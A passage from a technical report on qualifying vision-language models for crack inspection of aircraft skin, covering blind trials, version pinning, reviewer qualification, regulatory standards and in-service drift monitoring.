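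| Evidence against overfitting | The operator can't compare results with the training data | A blind trial covering every required flaw type and condition | Performance outside those conditions |
| Frozen software | The supplier can change or withdraw it | A pinned version with recorded settings, or a model on the operator's own computers | For a hosted model, changes behind the same version name |
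| Consistent output | Sampling can change the answer | The most probable token every time, with repeated runs to measure any remaining variation | Rare changes that the repeated runs didn't produce |

The training data are the hardest part to replace. With a supervised model, an assessor can see that the training set has 5,000 cracks in bare metal but only 12 under split paint, and ask for more painted specimens in the trial. With a hosted VLM, the assessor has to find the weak areas by experiment. The operator can look for patterns in the defects the model misses on the development photographs, then include many similar cases in the sealed trial.

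Physical reasoning is still useful for assessing the photograph, even though it can't explain the model. An engineer can calculate how many pixels a crack covers at 2 metres and test how far glare reduces its contrast. These results can justify the limits on distance, camera and light. Only a trial can support the claim that a VLM will report a clearly visible crack.

A VLM needs a larger blind trial than a conventional inspection procedure does. In a conventional qualification, physics can justify extending the results from ten difficult cracks to easier ones, but a VLM might find all ten and still miss an easier crack beside a repair patch. Without a convincing reason to expect similar results elsewhere, the assessor has to rely on the number and variety of flaws in the test. The sample plan's 120 cracks support one overall detection figure for the lighting, distances and surfaces in the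 plan. They provide no evidence about corrosion, which would need its own set of specimens if it were added to the requirement.

A hosted model also conflicts with the security of a blind trial. ENIQ tells the qualification body to make sure that no trial data leave the site, and to take particular care with equipment that has electronic memory. But using a hosted VLM means sending the photographs to a supplier. Even if the contract forbids the supplier from keeping them, the qualification body can't easily check that it complies. The safest course is to treat photographs as used once a supplier has received them, and to keep the reserve photographs offline until the next trial.

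An open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, avoids several of these problems. The operator can run it on a computer without an internet connection, store the exact files and confirm before each inspection that they haven't changed. If the operator trains the model further on its own labelled photographs, the assessor can examine those, but the original training data may still be unknown. The best open-weight models are also some months behind the leading commercial ones, though for this purpose a slightly weaker model that stays the same may be more useful.

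A VLM that drafts reports needs a narrower certificate than "qualified for inspection". If the trial supports its claims about the presence and position of cracks but not their length, the certificate should exclude length, and the software should remove length estimates from the draft so that they can't influence the reviewer. Causes and repair advice would need separate evidence, and for the aircraft skin they are probably best left to the engineer.

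### Keeping the qualified version in service

The trial by Elen and colleagues also shows how much an update can change performance. It included a commercial version of Trueflaw's software for welds between different metals. The version delivered in April 2025 found 92.5% of the flaws and missed three, which implies there were about 40. Only 44% of the indications it reported were real. A version delivered in June found every flaw but made more false calls.

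If the two versions were equally good at detection, all three disagreements would favour the new one by chance about one time in eight, so an operator who cares only about misses might welcome the update on weak evidence. More false calls could also break the 2% limit for the aircraft skin. If an update raised the false-call rate from 0.9% to 3%, the 9,900 sound photographs in the running example would produce 297 false reports instead of 89, and reviewers would need about ten more hours. Describing the update as an improvement would not establish that the qualification still applied.

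For the frozen version of a VLM, the operator should record the model's name, the full prompt, any text that software adds to the prompt, how images are shrunk or tiled, the sampling settings, the permitted output format and the program that turns answers into hits and misses. A new program that crops photographs differently can affect detection even if the model is identical.

ENIQ lets an operator make purely editorial changes to a procedure without a new assessment, provided that they can't affect the inspection. Even correcting a spelling mistake in a prompt changes the tokens that the model receives and may change its answers, so every change to the prompt should count as technical until a test shows otherwise.

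A pinned version is one that the supplier promises to keep available under a fixed name. The operator can't inspect the supplier's computers to confirm this, but it can save the qualified version's answers to 50 photographs and submit the same photographs again before each inspection. It first needs to know how many answers normally vary between runs. An unusual number of differences is a reason to stop. Matching answers are some evidence that the model hasn't changed, but not proof, since an update could affect only cracks that look unlike those in the photographs.

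Updates that the customer can't refuse are incompatible with this process. A site that relied on Boston Dynamics' automatically updated service for a qualified inspection would need a way to decline updates and continued access to the old version. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year reaches its next 5,000-hour inspection after 20 months, and the supplier may have withdrawn the model by then.

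For conventional equipment, an engineer can reduce the work of requalifying after later changes by justifying a range instead of a single setting. ENIQ gives the example of a replacement instrument, which may not need a full repeat of the qualification if it stays within the demonstrated range of every essential parameter. The same reasoning could apply to a new drone camera with the same resolution and contrast, but not to a new VLM, because there is no known set of measurements that would show the new model is within the old one's range. The operator can run both versions on the same photographs in service and use only the qualified version's results, but should still give the new version a sealed trial.

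The nuclear industry hasn't solved this problem for simpler models either. According to EPRI Journal, EPRI is still working with regulators and code-writing organisations on a process for requalifying a system whenever its algorithm changes.

### Qualifying the reviewers

Even when a model is frozen, the people using it must be able to use it properly. ENIQ accepts a general certificate such as ISO 9712 as part of the evidence, and adds job-specific examinations or blind trials when the certificate isn't enough for the inspection. In a team, qualifying only the people who analyse the data may be enough.

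For the drone inspection, the pilot should show that they can photograph every required rivet at the right distance. Reviewers need a blind trial on draft reports from the qualified version of the model, including some with known errors. The trial should measure how often they dismiss a true finding and, if their role includes looking for missed cracks, how often they find them. A certificate in ultrasonic testing would be little help with this task, and even one in visual testing doesn't normally show how well someone checks a machine's report.

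A new model version may also require retesting the reviewers. Reviewers who were good at correcting the old version's obvious mistakes may be poor at correcting the rare, plausible ones a new version might make. Qualification can't guarantee careful work from day to day, so ENIQ recommends further safeguards such as audits, repeat inspections and freedom from excessive time pressure.

### Where standards bodies and regulators stand

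ASTM's *Standard Guide for the Qualification and Control of the Assisted Defect Recognition* (E3327, 2021) covers software that helps people read digital X-ray images. It excludes systems that keep learning after qualification. A deep-learning model is acceptable if its training finishes before qualification and its code and parameters then stay fixed. The guide also isn't intended for systems whose results nobody reviews.

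ASTM limits the guide to deterministic systems, which give the same output for the same input. A frozen VLM that samples its words isn't deterministic. One that always chooses the most probable token comes closer, but its output may still vary slightly. Photographs are outside the guide's main scope, but ASTM notes that some of the concepts may suit other inspection methods.

Classification societies, which write technical rules for ships and check that ships meet them, have taken different approaches. Lloyd's Register has a guidance note on AI in nondestructive examination that covers development, validation, deployment and governance. Its advice is voluntary and doesn't replace existing qualification requirements. Responsibility for the result stays with qualified people and organisations, not the software.

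Lloyd's Register also has binding rules for advanced inspection methods on ships. Amin (2026), in *Acceptance and adoption of new and advanced NDE in maritime*, explains that each method must complete a qualification and demonstration programme and show reasonable equivalence to existing methods. The industry-wide requirement behind these rules lists particular ultrasonic and radiographic techniques but does not include AI that reads photographs. Equivalence is also a weak standard where the existing inspection is poor, because a model could meet it by matching a visual inspection that misses a third of the cracks.

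The French society Bureau Veritas provides more detailed guidance, but its *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (NI 692, 2025) "does not cover language models", so it leaves out VLMs. It does cover computer vision, so a system that passes a detector's results to a language model would fall only partly within the guidance.

Some of Bureau Veritas's advice would still help with a VLM. The company asks for a document that defines the conditions in which the system may operate, what counts as degraded operation and what people should do if the system fails. For the drone, the document could require the crew to stop if the camera loses focus, or to switch to manual inspection if the model's server is unavailable.

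The same guidance grades automation from A0 to A4 and human oversight from H1 to H4, but its corrosion example shows how hard these labels are to apply. In one task, the system recommends maintenance, and an operator verifies the recommendations and adjusts the schedule. Bureau Veritas labels this oversight H4, even though it defines H4 as human intervention only after an incident. An approver would learn more from a plain description of who looks at which photographs than from the label.

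Nuclear regulators have accepted AI that screens data for human analysts, as at Ringhals. Fully automatic analysis would require much more evidence and changes to regulation, according to EPRI Journal. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has been sponsoring research to support its decisions on proposals that use automated analysis. Its British counterpart commissioned a consultant's report from Adelard, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which considers how regulation could safely allow AI in nuclear operations but does not set rules.

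Aviation has general AI guidance but no equivalent of Ringhals for a VLM. A 2024 roadmap from the FAA, the US regulator, distinguishes AI that stays fixed after training from AI that continues to learn in service. The European regulator, EASA, published guidance the same year on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. Neither document sets a crack size that an inspection model must find. Lindgren (2024), of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, writes in *Validated and Deployable AI/ML for NDT Data Diagnostics* that engineering decisions need techniques with statistical bounds on their performance. A benchmark average would not be enough because it lacks such a bound, which an a90/95 provides.

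### Whether the EU AI Act applies

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject its output and stop it. The article applies only to high-risk systems, and an inspection model can become one in two main ways.

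The first applies to AI that is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, such as those on machinery, lifts and pressure equipment, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. A camera system built into a machine to stop it when a part cracks could qualify. A separate VLM that reads photographs of a pressure vessel during maintenance probably isn't a component of the vessel.

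The second applies to safety components used in managing and operating critical infrastructure, including road traffic and the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water. A VLM that decides which power-line photographs inspectors can skip could well fall into this group. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare for a human assessment or improve work a person has already finished. An independent second reading fits this exemption fairly easily, but partial replacement does not, because nobody assesses the photographs the model clears.

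The Act leaves detailed AI requirements for aviation products to aviation law, so a VLM that inspects aircraft skin is unlikely to come under Article 14 directly. The operator's lawyers should confirm this for the specific use.

Under the Act's original timetable, the high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026 to the infrastructure group and from 2 August 2027 to safety components of products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Operators should check the current consolidated text before relying on either timetable.

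Legal compliance wouldn't establish that the inspection works. The Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to declare its accuracy but doesn't specify how large a crack the system may miss. A system could have a stop button, clear instructions and well-informed reviewers and still have an a90/95 of 3 inches.

### Existing rules or new ones

Before Appendix VIII, inspectors followed detailed instructions and still missed flaws, so the industry began to test results instead. A new rule that required a certain type of model or a minimum number of training images could repeat the old mistake, which is a reason to use existing rules. ENIQ's method sets no such conditions and calls for a clear requirement and convincing evidence, whatever the technology. The Ringhals case shows that a neural network can pass.

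Existing rules also keep responsibility clear, because an operator already has to justify a new ultrasonic probe and control later changes to it. Treating AI as a special case could tempt a supplier to offer an ethics policy or a general AI certificate instead of a detection trial.

Supporters of new rules can point to gaps in the current documents. ENIQ's advice concentrates on supervised models, ASTM's guide requires deterministic ones, and Bureau Veritas excludes language models. None explains how to qualify a prompt, grade written maintenance advice or handle a supplier's changes to a hosted model. Qualification bodies could improvise answers, but two of them might reach opposite decisions on the same evidence.

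The law may also treat a machine's decision differently from a person's. The British Institute of Non-Destructive Testing (BINDT) held a workshop in 2022 that called for action on the resulting "regulatory distortions". Regulators, insurers and lawyers met at a later workshop to discuss what they would need before accepting automated decisions, and BINDT (2026) published its report in September. A good technical justification won't be enough if the operator's insurer refuses to cover an inspection that no person carried out.

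The existing approach is the better starting point for a narrow task with a fixed model and human review. An operator can define the cracks, run a blind trial and state the limits on a certificate without waiting for a law about VLMs. The most useful addition would be detailed guidance on changes to hosted models, undisclosed training data and the separate claims in a drafted report. Until standards bodies write that guidance, the operator and the qualification body should agree in writing, before the trial, which substitutes they will accept. If the supplier won't offer a fixed version, the operator should use the VLM only as an uncredited addition to a qualified inspection that doesn't depend on its answers.

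## Checking performance in service

Qualification shows how a system performed in its trial. Afterwards, the photographs, aircraft and software can change, and detection can get worse without anyone noticing, because a missed crack produces no report. The operator usually learns of a miss only when another inspection, a repair or a failure exposes the damage.

### Why a qualified system gets worse

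Some changes are gradual. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) gives the example of a factory that inspects magnetic tiles, where the sensor degrades, the light shifts with the seasons and batches of material vary. *On-Device Continual Learning for Unsupervised Visual Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Manufacturing* (2025) says that sudden changes, such as a new product variant or coating, can make a fixed model less accurate.

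The loss in performance varies widely. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) tested three conventional anomaly detectors on photographs of aero-engine blades. Real changes in camera angle, lighting or background lowered AUROC by 2 to 4 points. On other products, artificial noise, blur, shadows and distortion lowered it by 17 to 42 points.

Performance can fall even further on a new type of image. In *Are Foundation Models Ready for Industrial Defect Recognition?*, Baeuerle, Khanna and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on public photographs of surfaces such as carpet, tile and wood, and then on ultrasonic images of electronic packages from a factory. Its F2 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct and gives more weight to detection, fell from 0.99 to 0.37. Flagging every factory image as defective would have scored 0.41. The defects were detectable,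 since a conventional classifier trained on the factory images reached 0.82. Newer models may do better, but this model's score on the public photographs did not predict its poor performance on the factory images.

The wording of the prompt also affects performance. In *A VLM-based Method for Visual Anomaly Detection in Robotic Scientific Laboratories* (2025), GPT-4o's missed detections fell from 32.7% to 5.0% of all answers when the prompt specified what to check. An edit that removed such a detail could presumably increase missed detections.

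A model update can improve average performance and still miss flaws that the old version found. Sheng and Lu (2026) studied this kind of loss in text models in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. On one set of programming problems, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125, depending on the update, and the new versions failed 10 to 17 of those. No single warning signal, such as low confidence, reliably predicted which answers would go wrong.

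Pinning a hosted model's version helps, but its behaviour can still change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a pinned model's answers in June and August. One component of its bias had halved, while a related one was unchanged. The supplier's serving software, which customers can't pin, may have changed how often the model reasoned before answering.

### Rerunning a control set

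A control set is a fixed collection of photographs with known answers, which the operator runs through the system on a schedule. The sealed trial's photographs are suitable because the trial is over and the answers no longer need to be secret from the operator's engineers.

Suppose the set has 100 cracks, the system normally finds 90% of such cracks, and the operator sets an alarm at 16 misses.

| True detection rate | Chance of an alarm |
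|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 85% | 43% |
| 80% | 87% |
| 70% | Over 99% |

The set reliably detects a large fall in performance but often misses a small one. These figures assume each run is like a new draw of 100 cracks. With new cracks every month, an unchanged system would have about a 39% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

When the test set is fixed, a frozen model tends to miss the same cracks each time. If it has missed ten every month since qualification, 14 misses would be suspicious even though they wouldn't trigger the alarm. The operator should therefore compare the answers with earlier ones, photograph by photograph. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes measuring the share of inputs on which two versions give different outcomes.

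Suppose the new run finds 88 cracks instead of 90, missing seven that the earlier run found and finding five that it missed. Twelve answers have changed, and whether that matters depends on how often answers change anyway. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study in which two text models gave different answers on 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions. At 2.8%, chance would almost never produce 12 changes in 100 answers. At 7.0%, it would produce at least that many about one time in 20. The comparison should use the system's own rate, measured at qualification.

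The test set also needs photographs of uncracked surfaces, or a model that began to report cracks everywhere would pass. Separate counts for short cracks, glare and each type of surface are worth keeping, because performance on one can worsen while the total stays level.

Stored photographs test only the software, so they can't reveal a scratched lens, a drone that flies too far from the aircraft or a change of paint. To catch these problems, the operator can keep a few riveted panels with known cracks in the hangar and have the crew photograph them before each inspection. Ten panels are too few to estimate a detection rate, but they can show that a camera no longer focuses.

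*RADE* also recommends testing each update on fresh data from changed conditions. New photographs also help when the model is hosted, because the supplier may have trained on the old ones.

### Re-inspecting items reported sound

The control set contains only conditions that somebody thought to include. To find defects missed in service, the operator can take a random sample of the photographs that the model cleared and have technicians inspect the photographed areas by hand.

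If none of *n* sampled items has a flaw, the 95% upper bound on the flawed share is about 3/*n*. The rule comes from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives the largest flawed share *p* that would produce a flawless sample at least one time in 20.

In the running example of 10,000 photographs, the model finds 90 of the 100 cracks and clears 9,712 photographs, ten of which show a crack. The table shows what a clean sample means and how often the operator would get one if the model were working normally.

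| Photographs re-inspected | Upper bound on flawed share | Missed cracks that could remain | Lowest detection rate that fits | Chance of a clean sample with ten missed cracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 291 | 24% | 90% |
| 300 | 1% | 97 | 48% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 29 | 76% | 34% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 90% | 2% |

A model that misses more than half of the cracks can still produce a sample of 300 parts with no missed cracks. A sample of 3,000 with no missed cracks could confirm 90% detection, but a model with a true detection rate of 90% would almost always fail this test, because the sample would contain about three of its misses.

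Rarer flaws require larger samples. If 1% of photographs show a crack, it takes a clean sample of about 1,300 to show that detection is above 80%. If only 0.1% show one, it takes about 13,000, which is more than the whole inspection contains. The operator can pool samples over several inspections, but only if nothing important changed between them.

The bound also assumes that the second inspection finds every flaw. If it finds only 60%, the bound rises from 3/*n* to 5/*n*. Rereading the photographs is therefore a weak audit, and it can't find cracks that the camera failed to capture. Checking the aircraft with a probe is much better. Where an eddy current inspection is already due on some of the same rivets, comparing its results with the drafts takes little extra work and may cover thousands of holes.

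Random audits are best at catching a collapse in the detection rate. They can't show that a good rate has slipped by a few percentage points unless the operator re-inspects a large part of the fleet.

### Watching false calls in both directions

ENIQ suggests monitoring the false-call rate closely as an early warning. It argues that performance should deteriorate when a model receives data unlike its training data, and that this should show up first as extra false calls because sound items far outnumber flawed ones.

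The statistical half of this argument is convincing. The example has 9,900 sound photographs and only 100 cracked ones, and reviewers already identify false calls as part of their work. With an unchanged model, the number of false calls would normally fall between about 171 and 225. The real range is wider because photographs of one aircraft resemble each other, so the operator should set it from past inspections. If a fifth of the fleet had new paint and the model reported cracks on 10% of the sound photographs of those aircraft instead of 2%, false calls would rise from 198 to about 356.

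The other half assumes that an unfamiliar image makes the model report a flaw. That is natural for an anomaly detector, which flags whatever differs from its normal examples. A VLM may instead answer "no damage". If it did so for every photograph of the new paint, the figures would change like this:

| | Before the new paint | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cracks found, out of 100 | 90 | 72 |
| False calls | 198 | 158 |
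| Share of reports that are true | 31% | 31% |

An alarm set only for increases would not go off, and a supervisor might welcome the shorter queue. Reviewers would have no reason to complain either, because the same share of reports would be correct.

Published results don't always show whether a VLM's errors on unfamiliar images are misses or false calls. *IndusAgent* (2026) describes a VLM trained to use tools such as cropping and measurement, and tests it on products excluded from its industrial training. The model's balanced accuracy was 83.6% on the MVTec AD collection, 76.8% on VisA and 72.7% on MPDD. Balanced accuracy combines misses and false calls in one figure, so these results can't show whether ENIQ's signal would have worked.

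Results that report missed anomalies and false alarms separately show that VLMs can do badly on either measure. *MMAD* (2024), which introduced the benchmark discussed earlier, reports that among 2024 models, SPHINX missed 94% of anomalies, but fewer than 1% of its alarms were wrong. The larger version of LLaVA-1.5 found almost every anomaly, but 38% of its alarms were wrong. Changing models can therefore reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. Gemini 1.5 Flash missed 21% of anomalies, and 33% of its alarms were wrong. The larger Gemini 1.5 Pro missed 55% of anomalies, but 13% of its alarms were wrong. Someone who upgraded from Flash to Pro and checked only the alarms would have seen an improvement. Retraining can have the opposite effect. In *ADOPD* (2026), it raised a small inspection model's detection rate by 24 points, to 94%, but the share of its alarms that were right fell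 by 4 points.

More recent models still differ in this respect, at least on another task. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 labelled 68% of real photographs as AI-generated. Llama 4 Maverick mislabelled only 1.5%, but detected just 9% of the portraits made by ChatGPT-4o.

A VLM's false-call rate is worth watching, but it isn't evidence that detection has held up. The alarm should respond to a fall as well as a rise. *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026) also advises investigating any sudden change in how often a model flags items. The operator should also track "cannot judge" answers, and break all the counts down by paint, aircraft type and camera. In the example, this breakdown would show reports on the newly painted aircraft dropping to zero, which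 is much easier to notice than a fall of a fifth in the total.

Before service begins, the operator can also check whether its model tends to miss cracks or make false calls. It can test the model on photographs of 30 cracked and 100 sound panels in a finish that the qualification didn't cover. If the model misses most of the cracks and makes no false calls, ENIQ's warning sign won't work for that kind of change.

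### Tracing flaws found later

Whenever a crack is found by other means, the operator can investigate why the system missed it. The operator first estimates how long the crack was at the last inspection. At the growth rate in the sample requirement, a 2-inch crack found 5,000 flight hours after that inspection would have been about 1 inch long when the system missed it.

Some misses are expected even when the system has not got worse. The model in the worked example would miss about a third of half-inch cracks when working normally, but only one in 14 at 1 inch. Several misses at 1 inch deserve an investigation, as does a single miss at 3 inches.

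The investigator then works through the questions below in order and stops at the first "no".

| Question | What failed if the answer is no | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Does a photograph show the crack? | The image | Fly closer, change the angle or use another method |
| Did the model report damage at that place? | The model | Rerun the photograph and a close-up, then test similar cracks |
| Did the draft give the right rivet, damage type and length? | The report | Correct the form, or stop the model making that claim |
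| Did the reviewer accept the finding? | The reviewer | Check dismissals and retrain or retest |

If every answer is yes, the inspection worked and someone failed to act on it.

A faint line looks obvious to a person who knows that a crack is there, which can distort their judgment of whether the crack is visible in the photograph. The investigator should mix the photograph with a dozen similar ones of sound rivets and give them to someone who doesn't know which rivet is cracked. If that person can't pick out the crack, the image is the more likely cause of the miss.

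The operator can check performance in service only if it has kept the original photographs, the exact prompt, the model version, the draft and the reviewer's decision. It should keep these records for at least two inspection intervals, because a crack may go undetected through more than one inspection.

The silicon-sensor system at CERN shows how useful it can be to trace misses to their causes. Grönroos and colleagues examined the 12 anomalous images that their network missed. Two showed new kinds of anomaly, and ten showed light scratches or small dust particles. Some were missed because the software cuts each image into squares and can easily miss an anomaly on or near a grid line. More training examples alone might not have solved that problem. The researchers proposed checking the cleared images again with the grid shifted by half a square, which adds about 0.2 seconds per image.

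A count of traced misses leaves out the cracks that nobody has found yet, so it cannot serve as a detection rate. A year with no traced misses may mean that the system works well, or only that nobody has looked for cracks it missed.

### When to requalify

A full requalification repeats the whole process, starting with the requirement, while a partial one tests only what the change could affect. The triggers below are proposals for the aircraft-skin example.

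| Change or event | Response |
|---|---|
| Replacement camera of the same type | Photograph the control panels; no requalification if the results match |
| Camera, distance or lighting outside the qualified range | Partial: known cracks and sound panels under the new conditions |
| New paint or type of repair patch | Partial: cracked and sound panels with the new finish |
| Changed prompt, image processing or reference text | Control set first, then a sealed detection trial before use |
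| New model version | Full detection and false-call trial, and a retest of the reviewers |
| New aircraft type, material or kind of flaw | Full, starting with a new requirement |
| Control-set alarm, or an unexplained miss of a large crack | Return to manual inspection until someone finds the cause |

Changes to reference text are easy to overlook. If software adds procedures from a manual to the prompt, revising the manual changes the model's input even if the model stays the same. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists such updates, along with new models and prompts, as changes that may require a new assessment or even a notice to the regulator.

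*AI Assurance* (2026) rates changing the model and the prompt together as the riskiest kind of update. If detection falls, nobody can tell which change caused it. Operators should instead test the new model with the old prompt and the old model with the new prompt, and then test the new model and prompt together.

Some changes need less work because ENIQ accepts that earlier evidence can sometimes replace practical trials. This can apply when a system has already worked in a similar setting and the operator can show that its data haven't changed. A second hangar with the same aircraft, drones and lighting might qualify, and the operator could use the control panels to help prove it.

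Retraining on data from service needs particular care. *Trimming the Risk* (2024) warns that the model's own labels are likely to introduce errors in difficult cases. If the operator assumed that every photograph the model cleared showed sound metal, any cracks it missed would be labelled as sound in the training data.

### Published results from the field

Few developers have published data on how inspection models perform over time. No study appears to have tracked a VLM's misses and false calls through a year of industrial use.

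The available reports cover conventional systems. *DVQI* (2023) describes one at an electronics manufacturer that inspected about 55.5 million components on more than 90,000 circuit boards in its first 12 months. The detailed analysis covers only one month, when the system inspected 9,218 boards and caught 473 defective ones. One month is too short to show drift, and the number of defective boards caught doesn't show how many the system missed.

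CERN's results are more informative. On 15 sensor scans made after deployment, the network found 97.5% of anomalous images and made false calls on 6.3% of normal ones. On a separate test set, the same network found 94.9% and made false calls on 15.0%. Misses and false calls rose together, as ENIQ would expect, but the two sets may have differed in difficulty. Retraining with about twice as many anomalous examples cut false calls on the second set to 12.2% and raised detection to 96.3%. The gain in detection was only two images out of 136, so the evidence for it is weak.
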